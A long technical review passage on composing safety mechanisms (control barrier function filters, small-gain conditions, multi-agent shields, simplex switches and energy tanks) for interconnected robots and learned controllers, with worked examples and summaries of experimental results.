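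The same researchers' later theorem avoids the error. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2022), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints*, keep the sign of the neighbour's barrier. Without the extra derivatives that the paper adds for position limits, their condition on the first system is

$$\dot h_1 \ge -\alpha_1(h_1) + \phi_1(h_2) - \gamma_1(|u_1|)$$

where $\phi_1$ has the same sign as $h_2$. A neighbour can now lower the bound only when it is outside its own safe set. The 2020 example fails this test at the point above, as it should.

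Under the signed condition, the gains matter only when something pushes a system out of its safe set. If both systems start safe and there is no outside disturbance, $h_1$ cannot fall below zero, however strong the coupling is, because $h_2$ is still non-negative when $h_1$ reaches zero. But if a gust has pushed one system outside its set, the signed condition allows that system to push the other out too. The small-gain condition then keeps the two excursions from amplifying each other. Lyu and colleagues apply the theorem to two inverted pendulums on carts joined by a spring, each with its own controller.

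The signed condition is hard to meet because it requires that a safe neighbour never push a system toward an unsafe state. Many real couplings would fail this condition. For example, a car that is safely in its own lane can still be a hazard to the car beside it.

### Building one barrier from many

*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Interconnected Control Systems* (Jagtap, Swikir and Zamani, 2020) extends the small-gain approach to networks. It gives each system a local barrier and uses the opposite sign convention, so low values are safe. Each barrier must be large whenever its system sends a large signal to its neighbours. A system with a low barrier value therefore cannot disturb its neighbours much, which prevents the problem in the 2020 example.

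The product of the gains around every loop in the network must be less than 1, including loops through many systems. If it is, designers can rescale the local barriers and use their maximum as a barrier for the whole network. Jagtap and colleagues use this to design controllers for a ring of heated rooms and a fully connected network of oscillators, each with 10,000 state variables, which is far too many for a direct search for one barrier.

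The theorem defines a state as unsafe only if every system is in its own unsafe region at once, such as when all the rooms overheat together. To rule out a single overheated room, designers have to set stricter thresholds, so that the highest starting value of any rescaled barrier is no greater than the lowest unsafe value of any other.

A controller needs only its own state if designers can prove that a single command is safe for every signal its neighbours might send. If the safe command depends on the signal, the controller must also receive its neighbours' states while it runs.

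Bieker, Kussaba and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems*, treat systems that switch between modes or jump suddenly, and test their method on a model of an epidemic. Their local conditions contain the neighbours' barriers with their signs, as in the 2022 theorem, and they combine the barriers using a weighted sum or a weighted maximum. The maximum covers the case where one unsafe system makes the whole network unsafe. Designers can't construct these local barriers independently, because each condition refers to the others. The paper also gives a stricter version without this dependence, so that separate teams can work in parallel.

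Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026) generalise the problem in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. A control barrier morphism is their abstract version of a CBF. They prove that barriers for a joined system combine into one if they agree on whatever the parts share and if, in every state, at least one joint command satisfies all of them. The second condition does not follow from the first, because each barrier may have a safe command in every state while no single command satisfies both, as with the car between the wall and the lorry.

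Their main application is a filter that works on a simplified model of a robot, such as one in which the robot can take any velocity instantly. A lower-level controller then makes the real robot follow that velocity, with some error. Let $b$ be the barrier evaluated on the real robot and $V$ a measure of the tracking error. Suppose

$$\dot b \ge -\alpha b - \gamma V, \qquad \dot V \le -\lambda V$$

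so the error weakens the barrier condition at a rate set by $\gamma$ but dies away at rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda > \alpha$, define $H = (\lambda - \alpha)\,b - \gamma V$. Differentiating gives

$$\dot H \ge -\alpha(\lambda - \alpha)\,b + \alpha\gamma V = -\alpha H$$

If $H$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and so does $b$. Earlier researchers had proved this; Ames and colleagues derive it from the general theorem.

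The lower controller must therefore correct its errors faster than the filter lets the robot approach the edge. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, $\lambda = 5$ per second and $\gamma = 1$, the initial error $V$ can be up to four times the margin $b$. If $\lambda$ is 1.1 per second instead, the initial error can be at most a tenth of the margin.

### Gain bounds and matching ports

A passivity proof does not limit how strongly two systems can affect each other. Two arms that hold the same steel beam are coupled almost rigidly, so a small movement of one produces a large force on the other. The passivity proof still holds in this case, but a small-gain proof would fail because the gains between the arms are too large.

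Small-gain theorems don't need signals that multiply to give power, so they can apply when one room's temperature disturbs the next, or when one car's speed affects the car behind without any force passing between them. Passivity at a contact port gives no useful information about such cars. Delay is also less of a problem. The classical small-gain theorems for stability tolerate it because it shifts a signal in time without making it larger, but the barrier versions above assume that each system responds to its neighbours' present states.

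However, someone must calculate the gains from models and multiply them around every loop. A new connection can create a new loop, so adding a link between systems that have already passed may invalidate the proof for the network.

### Shields that rely on promises

A shield treats everything outside its controller as an opponent, including other shielded agents. This is often too pessimistic for any shield to exist.

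*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a line of ten cars. Each car except the leader has its own controller, which must keep the gap to the car in front between 0 and 200 metres. The controller sees only that gap and the speeds of the two cars. In the model, a collision brings both cars to an uncontrollable halt. A car in the middle can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and once halted it can't control the gap ahead. So no shield for that car can guarantee that the gap stays within the limits whatever the car behind does.

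The solution is to design each shield on the assumption that the car behind will not cause a crash. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. That shield's guarantee becomes the assumption for the next car, and so on up the line. Logicians call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The order matters because if the safety proofs for two systems each assume that the other system is safe, both proofs can be valid while the systems fail together.

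Computing a separate shield for each car takes much less time than computing one central shield for all of them. With three cars, the researchers stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre gap, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers copied it to all nine controlled cars, whose shields don't communicate at runtime.

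The method has two limitations. People have to write the guarantees by hand, and there must be a way to order the agents so that no agent's guarantee depends on a later agent's. Some tasks have no such order. For example, two cars side by side on a narrow road can each hold their lane only if the other does.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check such circular promises together. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Their algorithm first checks that the promises together imply the global safety rule. It then builds a model that tracks the environment and the status of every promise, and repeatedly removes states until, in each one that remains, it can give every agent a non-empty list of allowed actions. The lists must be chosen so that every combination of one action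 per agent keeps all the promises and leads to another remaining state.

The circularity does no harm because the proof is by induction over time. If all the promises hold now and every agent chooses from its list, all the promises hold at the next step, so no agent's proof has to come before the others'.

In the simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. Without promises, each shield has to allow for the other agent choosing 1, so both agents must choose 0. If the team's reward is highest when the first agent chooses 1, the shields rule out the best safe outcome. If the second agent promises to choose 0, the first agent's shield can allow it to choose 1.

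In a larger task, a runner must pass through two doors, each of which stays open only while another agent stands on a plate. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield has to allow for the possibility that the other agents might walk off, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. If a contract commits those agents to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

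In three of the six test tasks, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen rule. In the others, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary ones and came close to a centrally controlled team. The algorithm also generates candidate promises from a limited vocabulary. It certified 22 of the 12,001 contracts it considered in a car-following task and 390 of 4,097 in a foraging task.

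The guarantee still depends on the finite model of the whole team that Adalat and colleagues need to compute the shields. At runtime the agents don't have to communicate, as long as each can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes. During training they may switch to another certified contract, but only between episodes, and all the agents must switch together.

### When one switch breaks another's assumption

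A simplex switch in one system can make a connected system unsafe. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 5 metres apart. The second car's monitor is designed on the assumption that the first car never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, which is true of the first car's usual controller. The second car can brake at 8 metres per second squared after a half-second reaction, so its monitor accepts the gap. Then the first car's wrapper switches to its backup controller, which also brakes at 8. The second car would need a gap of 10 metres to stop safely, so it hits the first car after 1.5 seconds, at a relative speed of 4 metres per second. Both wrappers worked as designed, but the second car's assumption didn't cover the first car's backup controller.

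The same thing can happen between components of one machine. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) consider a small rover with no map that must visit a series of targets without hitting anything or running out of power. A planning component chooses the targets and a navigation component steers, and each has its own simplex switch.

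When the battery gets low, the planner's backup commands a return to the last charging station. This is safe only if the rover can get there on its remaining energy. The usual navigation controller cannot guarantee that, since it might take a long detour around an obstacle. The navigation backup retraces the path the rover took from the station, and that path is free of obstacles and requires a known amount of energy. The planner's switch must therefore force the navigation component to switch to its backup too. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and implement it with a direct signal between the two monitors.

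Each component has a contract that lists what it assumes and what it guarantees. The planner's monitor needs only the promise that the return trip costs at most $(1 + \varepsilon)$ times the outward trip. It orders a return when the battery level $B$ satisfies

$$B \le E_{\text{step}} + E_{\text{back}} + E_{\text{turn}} + (1 + \varepsilon)\,E_{\text{out}}$$

The terms on the right cover one more planning step at full power, the trip back from wherever that step leads, turning round, and retracing the path so far. The designers can calculate these terms without knowing how the navigation component steers. A single monitor for the whole rover would require analysing all $2^n$ combinations of main and backup controllers for $n$ components.

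In simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero, which assumes perfect motion and position estimates. A real rover would need a larger reserve, because a little wheel slip would use up the remaining 0.07 units.

### What each side has to know

| Wrapper | Knowledge of neighbours | Conditions on the connection | Joint guarantee |
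|---|---|---|---|
| Energy tank | That they are passive at the shared port | Matching ports; a power-preserving link; delay handled | The group is passive, and its energy budget is the sum of the separate budgets |
| CBF filter | How strongly they can disturb it, and sometimes their current states | Gains that shrink round every loop, or barriers that some joint command always satisfies | The group stays in a joint safe set, or leaves it by a limited amount under outside disturbance |
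| Shield | The promises that their shields enforce | Promises in a non-circular order, or certified all together on a model of the team | The team obeys the global rule, as long as the model covers everything that can happen |
| Simplex switch | What their main and backup controllers guarantee | Contracts that fit together; coordinated switching where one backup relies on another | The properties that the contracts jointly imply |

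The differences matter most when engineers replace one unit. They need only check a new passive robot on its own, then add its energy budget to the group's total. With barriers, they must recalculate the gains on every loop through the new unit. With shields or simplex switches, the old proofs still hold if the new unit meets the same guarantees under the same assumptions. Otherwise, every neighbour whose proof relied on those guarantees needs a new one.

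## When a barrier filter preserves passivity and when it destabilises the loop

To make a robot passive where it touches the world and also keep it out of forbidden states, a designer can add a CBF filter after a passive controller. The filter keeps the state in the safe set by changing forces, but the changed forces do a different amount of work, so the loop may no longer be passive. The filter can also leave the robot stuck short of its target, or make it oscillate or diverge, even if the controller alone would have brought it to rest.

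### The power a filter injects

Suppose the unfiltered loop is passive with storage function $S$ and loses energy to friction and damping at a rate $d_p$. The filter adds a correction $\mu$ to the command. If $y$ is the velocity paired with that command and $\nu$ is the force from outside, then

$$\dot S = -d_p + y^\top \mu + y^\top \nu$$

The middle term is the power that the filter injects. The loop stays passive with respect to $S$ exactly when this power never exceeds $d_p$. Califano substitutes the filter's closed-form correction to get a condition that designers can check state by state. With $b$ again the direction in command space that raises the barrier fastest, and $\Psi$ the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the barrier condition, the theorem requires

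$$-\,\frac{y^\top b}{\|b\|^2}\,\Psi \;\le\; d_p \qquad \text{whenever } \Psi < 0$$

The filter acts only when $\Psi$ is negative, so the sign of the injected power depends on $y^\top b$. The filter brakes if the safest direction to push is against the motion. If that direction is along the motion, the filter adds energy that existing losses have to absorb.

The formula on the left gives the filter's power for any controller, so engineers can also use it to monitor a filter around a neural network. But the theorem assumes that the loop is passive without the filter, and a network that outputs raw torques does not ensure this.

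### A filter that adds energy by weakening a force

A 1-kilogram mass slides on a frictionless track and must stay on the negative side of a wall at $x = 0$. Its controller acts like a spring of stiffness 1 newton per metre anchored at $x = 2$, beyond the wall, so it commands a force of $2 - x$. The loop is passive, with storage function

$$S = \tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12 (x-2)^2$$

The filter uses $h = -v - x$, the high-order barrier for the wall with both rates set to 1 per second. Suppose the mass is at $x = -1$ and moving away from the wall, with $v = -0.5$. The spring commands 3 newtons towards the wall. Since $h = 1.5$, the barrier condition $-u - v \ge -h$ allows at most 2 newtons. The filter therefore changes the force by $-1$ newton, which injects $(-1)(-0.5) = 0.5$ watts. The loop has no losses to absorb this power, so it fails Califano's condition.

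A filter can add energy by weakening the spring force when that force is slowing the mass down. As the mass moves away, the spring's stored energy grows at 1.5 watts. The full 3 newtons would reduce the kinetic energy at the same rate, but 2 newtons reduce it at only 1 watt, so the total energy rises.

If the filter's model included friction on the track, the filter would cut the command further to compensate, and the injected power would still exceed the losses by 0.5 watts.

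The mass turns round after a third of a second, having gained about 0.1 joules. From then on the filter removes energy, and the mass comes to rest at the wall.

The theorem tests only one storage function, however, and this loop is still passive with a different one:

$$W = \tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12 x^2$$

When $v > -1$, the filter reduces the command to $-x - 2v$, which is a damped spring anchored at the wall. When $v \le -1$, the filter leaves the command unchanged, and the command equals the force of a spring anchored at the wall plus 2 newtons opposing the motion. In both cases $W$ rises by no more than the energy supplied from outside. So the energy accounting based on $S$ no longer holds with the filter, but the mass remains passive at its port. A designer whose loop fails the condition should look for another storage function before giving up on passivity.

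Moving the spring's anchor to the safe side of the wall removes the problem even for the original kind of storage function. Suppose the controller also has damping $d$, in newton-seconds per metre. If $d$ is below 2, the filter acts only when the mass is moving quickly towards the wall, so it only brakes. If $d$ is above 2, the filter sometimes adds energy as the mass moves away, but always less than the damping removes.

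Some filters destroy passivity for every storage function. In *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024) built barriers that keep a machine's energy above a minimum. They simulated a double pendulum with friction in both joints and switched the filter on after 10 seconds, when the swing was dying away. The pendulum settled into a steady cycle in which the filter replaced the energy lost to friction. They wanted this behaviour because walking needs a similar supply of energy. But a brake attached to such a machine could draw power from it indefinitely, which is impossible with a passive system.

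### Barriers that can only brake

Califano also identifies a family of barriers that never add energy:

$$h(q, \dot q) = -K(q, \dot q) + \alpha_E\, \bar h(q) + \bar E$$

Here $K$ is the kinetic energy, $\bar h$ is any smooth function of position, and $\alpha_E$ and $\bar E$ are constants. A force affects this barrier only through the kinetic energy, so the quickest way to raise $h$ is to push directly against the motion. Substituting this into the formula for injected power leaves only $\Psi$, which is negative whenever the filter acts.

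With $\alpha_E = 0$, the barrier simply caps kinetic energy. With a positive $\alpha_E$ and $\bar h$ equal to the distance from an obstacle, it allows less kinetic energy as the obstacle gets closer. The stopping-distance barrier used earlier for the mass and wall belongs to this family. In the example above, it would leave the 3-newton command unchanged because the mass is moving away from the wall.

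Califano simulated a cart with a pole attached, without friction, so that only the filter could remove energy. The controller acted like a spring, pulling the cart towards a point 1 metre away. In one set of runs, the system started with 3 joules and the filter capped its kinetic energy. The filter removed energy each time the kinetic energy was about to reach the cap, and a lower cap left smaller oscillations. In another set, starting with 6 joules, a barrier with $\alpha_E = 10$ kept the cart from passing a chosen position, again only by removing energy.

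A larger $\alpha_E$ brings the safe set closer to a pure position limit but requires harder braking. For a 1-kilogram mass approaching a wall, $\alpha_E$ is the braking force, in newtons, that the barrier relies on. The theorem assumes unlimited actuators, so the designer has to keep $\alpha_E$ within what the motors can deliver.

### Getting stuck behind an obstacle

A filter that only brakes cannot increase the stored energy, but it can still stop the machine in the wrong place. For example, a controller directly sets the velocity of a robot moving in a plane. The target is the origin, and an obstacle, a disc of radius 1, is centred at $(2, 0)$. If the robot arrives at $(3, 0)$, the controller commands it straight into the disc. The filter removes that motion, and because the command has no sideways component, the robot stays at $(3, 0)$.

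Whether this matters depends on what happens to a robot slightly off the line. Suppose the controller corrects the forward error at rate $k_1$ and the sideways error at rate $k_2$. At a small angle $\theta$ round the disc from the stuck point, the robot slides along the edge at

$$\dot\theta \approx (3k_1 - k_2)\,\theta$$

When the rates $k_1$ and $k_2$ are equal, $\theta$ grows, so the robot goes around the disc and reaches the origin. If $k_2$ is more than three times $k_1$, $\theta$ shrinks, and robots that start in a whole region behind the disc get stuck. Without the filter, either controller would bring the robot to the origin from any starting point.

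*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves that, for a controller that would otherwise settle at a target inside the safe set, these extra resting points lie on the edge of the set. Their positions do not depend on which valid barrier function or rate the designer chooses. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if every extra resting point is either stable or a saddle, the saddles outnumber the stable points by one. A saddle attracts the robot from a few directions and repels it in others. The disc follows this rule. It has one saddle when the rates are equal, and a stable point with a saddle on either side when $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 4$. The designer therefore cannot avoid having at least one extra resting point, and can at best make it unstable.

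With several barriers, robots can also get stuck where the edges of safe sets meet. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) analyses this case. Some designers add a stability condition to the filter's optimisation to pull the machine towards its target, but this can create resting points inside the safe set too. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) give a modification that removes all the interior points and one type on the boundary, without weakening the safety guarantee.

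In three dimensions, the filtered system can circle forever. The 2025 paper places a ball of radius 1 at $(2, 0, 0)$ in a system that would otherwise spiral in to the origin. On the far side of the ball, the filter cancels the inward part of the motion and leaves the rotation. The state follows a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface, whatever barrier function and rate the designer uses. In two dimensions, a high enough rate prevents such cycles.

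### Variables outside the barrier

A barrier on one variable can make another grow without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three variables and one command $u$:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = u, \qquad \dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + a x_3$$

The filter must keep $x_1$ non-negative. The nominal controller stabilises the system for either sign of $a$. With $a = -1$, $x_3$ decays by itself, and the filtered system still reaches its target. With $a = 1$, $x_3$ tends to grow, and in the simulation it blew up while the filter kept $x_1$ non-negative.

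The cause is the constraint, so a better filter would not help. With $a = 1$, subtracting the first equation from the third gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_3 - x_1) = (x_3 - x_1) + 4x_1$$

As long as $x_1 \ge 0$, the last term cannot be negative. If $x_3$ starts above $x_1$, the gap at least doubles every 0.7 seconds under any controller that obeys the rule. To bring $x_3$ down, the controller would have to make $x_1$ negative for a while.

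A system is minimum phase if its remaining variables stay stable while the controller holds its output at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt this idea to barriers, where the controller only has to keep the output non-negative. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the whole state can stay bounded if some safe choice of command stabilises the remaining variables and the barrier's rates are high enough.

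Another simulation used a cart that had to keep its pole within 60 degrees of upright. A plain filter kept the pole within the limit, but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to stabilise the cart as well still let it drift when the barrier's rate was 2 per second, but kept everything bounded when the rate was 10 per second. Another version had one motor driving the cart and one at the pole's hinge. The plain filter again made the cart drift. Adding a stability condition for the cart to the filter's optimisation stopped the drift, and the pole still reached its target angle.

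*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives a test for linear plants with one linear constraint. The filtered loop switches between two sets of linear equations, one with the filter idle and one with it active. If the matrix for the active filter has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories grow without bound. If the number of such eigenvalues is odd, there is also an unwanted equilibrium. When the plant has only one actuator, these results do not depend on the nominal controller's gains, the barrier's rates or the weights in the optimisation. If such a loop fails the test, retuning cannot fix it, and engineers have to change the constraint or add an actuator.

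### Two stable modes that diverge together

A filtered loop can diverge even if it is stable with the filter idle and with the filter active. Marchese, Carrasco and colleagues published an example in 2025, and Lawan, Carrasco and Su analyse it in detail in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026).

Two 1-kilogram masses sit on a line, joined by a weak spring with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre. A motor pushes the second mass, and the first must not go more than 1 centimetre past its target. The nominal controller is a standard optimal design that brings both masses to rest. The motor affects the first mass only through the spring, so the barrier needs four differentiations before the motor's force appears. The barrier therefore has four rates, and the designers set them all to a common value $\alpha$.

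Both masses start at rest, 5 metres from the target on the permitted side. The outcome depends on $\alpha$:

- At 0.8 per second, the filter acts once and the masses settle.
- At 2 per second, the filter keeps switching on and off, and the oscillation dies away slowly.
- At 4 per second, the oscillation grows without limit. The change from decay to growth comes at about 3.25.

The first mass satisfies the constraint in all three runs. Even in the run that diverges, its growing swings all stay on the permitted side.

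Each mode is stable, but a stable system's state can grow before it shrinks. If the filter switches off just as the state has grown in a direction that the other mode also amplifies at first, each switch adds to the growth.

The example also shows that no single rule for choosing the rate works everywhere. A high rate prevents cycles in the plane and helps keep the cart bounded, but here it causes the divergence.

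### A passivity test for switching

One way to rule out this kind of divergence is to find a common quadratic Lyapunov function. This is a single energy-like function, $V = x^\top P x$, that is positive away from the target and decreases in both modes, so switching between them cannot make the state diverge. Mestres and colleagues had already shown that such a function guarantees exponential convergence to the target from every starting state, and they gave matrix inequalities for designing a controller that has one. In a simulation of an airliner-sized aircraft with a roll-rate limit of 0.4 radians per second, a standard optimal controller already met their conditions.

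Lawan and colleagues turn the search for this function into a passivity test. Let $p(s)$ be the characteristic polynomial of the unfiltered loop, whose roots describe how that loop settles. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the product of the factors $(s + \alpha_i)$, one for each of the barrier's rates. Provided the two modes differ and the polynomials share no root, a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists if and only if

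$$\operatorname{Re}\left\{\frac{p(i\omega)}{\varphi(i\omega)}\right\} > 0 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega, \text{ including the limit } \omega \to \infty$$

Engineers call such a ratio strictly positive real. A system with this transfer function is passive with some margin, and its storage function is the Lyapunov function the designer needs. But that system is a mathematical construction, so passing the test does not show that the robot is passive where it touches its environment.

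The test requires the angle between two complex numbers to stay below 90 degrees at every frequency. For the two masses, the angle first reaches 90 degrees when $\alpha = 0.9138$, at a frequency of 0.96 radians per second. Above that rate no common quadratic function exists, but the simulated masses still settle until $\alpha$ reaches about 3.25. The test is therefore exact for the existence of this kind of certificate but conservative as a test of stability.

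The single mass and wall can go through the same test. With the spring's anchor on the safe side and damping $d$, the polynomials are $p = s^2 + ds + 1$ and $\varphi = (s+1)^2$, and the real part has the same sign as

$$(1 - \omega^2)^2 + 2d\omega^2$$

This is positive for any positive $d$, so the test certifies that the mass settles at its target for every such $d$ except $d = 2$, where the modes coincide and the filter never acts. With its anchor on the safe side, this damped spring therefore remains passive and stable when a designer adds the filter.

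Lawan and colleagues also show how to redesign the controller with gains that satisfy the barrier condition everywhere, so the filter never acts. For the two masses with $\alpha = 4$, gains half as large are enough to pass the test. But the redesigned controller would command 6,400 newtons at the simulation's starting position, where the original commands 5. The method does not account for actuator limits, and the required gains grow with the fourth power of $\alpha$ in this example. Lowering the barrier's rate to 0.8 is more practical, although the filter then intervenes earlier.

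The theorem covers a linear plant, a linear controller and a single straight-edged constraint. It also requires full relative degree, which means that the command appears only after as many differentiations as there are state variables, so no variables are left over to drift as they do in Choi's example. A neural network is not a linear controller, so the theorem would apply only approximately, near a target where engineers can linearise the network.

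### Training the controller with its filter

Designers can also optimise the controller and the filter together. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulate the filtered loop from many starting points and penalise trajectories that stay far from the target. The optimiser adjusts the controller's gains, the barrier's rate and the weights in the filter's optimisation. Every update keeps the unfiltered controller stable, so the designer can stop training at any point without losing that stability.

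They tested this on a robot in the plane whose velocity the controller sets directly:

| Environment | Extra resting points before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | One stable, one unstable | None observed |
| Outside one round obstacle | One stable | No stable point; one unstable point appears to remain |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three stable, one unstable | Unstable points only |

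After training, all the simulated trajectories reached the target without entering a forbidden region. But the optimiser works from a sample of starting points, and its convergence theorem does not guarantee that every stable trap will disappear. The controllers were linear, with only a few adjustable parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large networks.

Joint training also makes the wrapper less independent of the controller. The safety proof still holds after retraining, but the test results showing that the robot reaches its target apply only to the controller and filter trained together, so engineers would have to repeat the tests.

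### Energy limits as barrier conditions

The tank's level is a state variable too, so a filter can treat "the tank must not run empty" as a barrier. Take $h = T - \varepsilon$, where $T$ is the energy in the tank and $\varepsilon$ its minimum. With a rate $\gamma$, the barrier condition on the command $w$ becomes

$$w^\top \dot q \le \gamma\,(T - \varepsilon)$$

Califano credits Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini (2022) with combining barriers and energy tanks to make a command passive when it might not be. The passivity condition is linear in the command, so designers can add it to the same quadratic program as the obstacle barriers.

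The condition also limits power, and the limit shrinks as the tank drains. In the earlier example of a faulty controller pushing a mass towards a wall, a plain half-joule tank cut the force to zero after 1 second. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and $\varepsilon = 0$, the barrier version starts to taper the force smoothly after 0.41 seconds, and the tank never quite empties. The mass hits the wall at 0.96 metres per second, only slightly slower than the 1 metre per second with the plain tank, because the controller still uses most of the tank's energy before impact.

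Designers who want a fixed power limit can add $w^\top \dot q \le P_{\max}$ as another linear condition. The tank that Michel, Saveriano and Lee proposed in 2024 uses barrier conditions to limit both energy and power, and changes the command smoothly to avoid the abrupt cut-off of a classical tank.

An energy limit can conflict with an obstacle barrier. Suppose a forklift drives towards a parked robot whose energy tank is empty. The obstacle barrier requires the robot to move away, which takes energy, but the tank's condition doesn't allow it to use any. No command satisfies both constraints, so the designer has to decide in advance which one to relax.

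Placing the two wrappers in series leaves the same choice. If the tank comes last, it can cut the force needed to keep the robot clear of an obstacle. If the filter comes last, the tank does not account for the energy the filter injects, so the passivity proof may fail.

The kinetic-energy barriers avoid this conflict when the obstacles are stationary. Their corrections only remove energy, so the filter can come after the tank without affecting the passivity proof. If one quadratic program enforces both conditions, braking hard enough always satisfies both, provided the motors are strong enough. Whatever the learned controller then commands, the wrapped robot stays passive and out of the forbidden region as long as the model is accurate.

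## Experiments with energy tanks around learned policies

A learned controller chooses its commands using a policy, usually a neural network. The passivity theorem for energy tanks holds whatever the controller commands, so it applies to neural networks without experimental support. Experiments are useful for other questions, such as whether a trained policy can still finish its task on a limited energy budget and whether real hardware stays within the limits.

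### A door and a pendulum

Zanella and colleagues started with a door-opening policy that other researchers had trained without a tank. In simulation, a seven-joint Franka Panda arm had to turn a handle and open a door whose position changed in every episode. The policy output target joint velocities 50 times a second, and a proportional controller converted them into torques.

The team set the tank's budget to the most energy the policy used in any of 100 undisturbed episodes, then applied an external force to the arm. The disturbed policy could otherwise have kept using energy indefinitely, but the tank stopped it once it had used the budget. The team did not have to retrain or alter the network. However, they chose a force that would empty the tank, so the test shows that the cut-off works but doesn't measure how often it would help in practice.

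They also trained policies to swing a motorised pendulum upright and hold it there, with five training runs without a tank and five with one, each using a different random seed. The team set the budget by the same method, using a policy trained without a tank. Both groups earned about the same reward by the end, but during training the policies without a tank could use almost 50 times as much energy.

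Much of that gap follows from the set-up, because an episode with a tank ended as soon as the energy budget ran out. The results after training are more informative. Policies trained with the tank used less energy than policies trained without it, moved more smoothly and held the rod just as close to upright. They took longer to train because the early endings interrupted exploration.

### Training with the tank on or off

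Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume the Markov property, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An energy tank can violate this assumption. Suppose the pendulum is twice at the same angle and speed, and the policy commands the same torque both times. The motor pushes the rod if the tank holds 2 joules but does nothing if the tank is empty. The outcomes differ because the tank's level depends on everything the policy has done since the episode began. Without the Markov property, most algorithms lose their convergence proofs, and their long-term predictions can get worse.

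Zanella and colleagues describe two fixes. Designers can add the tank's level to the policy's inputs, although they may then have to retune the training. They can instead end the episode when the tank empties, as the team did with the pendulum, so that the policy never has to act with a disabled motor. The reward must then never be negative, or training may favour policies that drain the tank early to avoid further penalties.

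The team says that ending the episode restores the Markov property, but it does so only partly, because how soon the episode will end still depends on the tank's level, which the policy cannot observe.

Another approach is to train without the wrapper and make the energy limit a constraint on learning. Zhang and colleagues do this, as do Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026) in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*. In the second design, the algorithm penalises policies that use too much energy and raises the penalty for as long as the average policy exceeds the limit. Episodes continue after the tank is empty so the algorithm can learn which actions empty it.

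Training a policy this way does not guarantee that it will satisfy the energy constraint. Piccinelli and colleagues point out that the optimisation may not satisfy the constraint exactly, and that the policy learns about energy only in the states it visits during training. Both teams therefore turn on the wrapper at deployment.

### A maze explored by touch

Zhang and colleagues had a robot arm find its way through a maze by touch, without a camera. They trained policies with and without energy constraints and tested both kinds with and without a filter. They repeated the training with 10 random seeds and ran 100 episodes in each test. The filter had an energy budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts, so the budget would last at least 12 seconds.

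| Constraint during training | Average successes in 100 test episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 8 J budget | 99.3 |
| 4 J budget | 91.3 |
| Budget plus flow limit | 62 (spread 40.1) |

An 8-joule budget barely reduced the number of successes, and halving it reduced them by about eight more. The flow limit reduced them much further. The 10 training runs averaged 62 with a spread of 40.1, so their scores must have been scattered across the range from 0 to 100, and a designer who trained only one policy could have got almost any result. This matters because power limits are hard to do without. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review of safety constraints, describes them as just as crucial as energy limits.

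The policies trained without constraints finished the maze every time but easily broke the energy limits. Training with a budget made policies use less energy, and adding the filter at deployment enforced the limits on any policy, however it was trained.

Two force violations still occurred with the filter on. The filter limits only energy and power, so it does not rule out excessive force.

The team also ran three trials of each set-up on a real Franka arm. The only failure came from a policy trained without energy constraints. It is unclear from the paper whether the filter was on in that run, so either the policy's training or the filter's intervention could have caused the failure. Three trials are also too few to rank the set-ups, because a system that succeeds only 37 per cent of the time would still pass all three about 5 per cent of the time.

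### Smooth and jerky policies on the same budget

In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained some of their policies with the energy tank on. Their wrapper scales down commands that would exceed a power limit or the remaining energy budget. They compared policies that chose a new velocity at every control step with policies that adjusted the parameters of a smooth path covering the whole movement.

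In simulated box-pushing, the path-based policy with a tank learned quickly and steadily and had the lowest peak power. The step-by-step policy learned more slowly even with a tank, and without one it was the least stable of the four variants.

Both kinds then slid a tool through a real plastic maze with the tank on and the same power budget:

| Measure | Path-based policy | Step-by-step policy |
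|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Contact force (95th percentile) | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Average progress through the maze | 70% | 76% |

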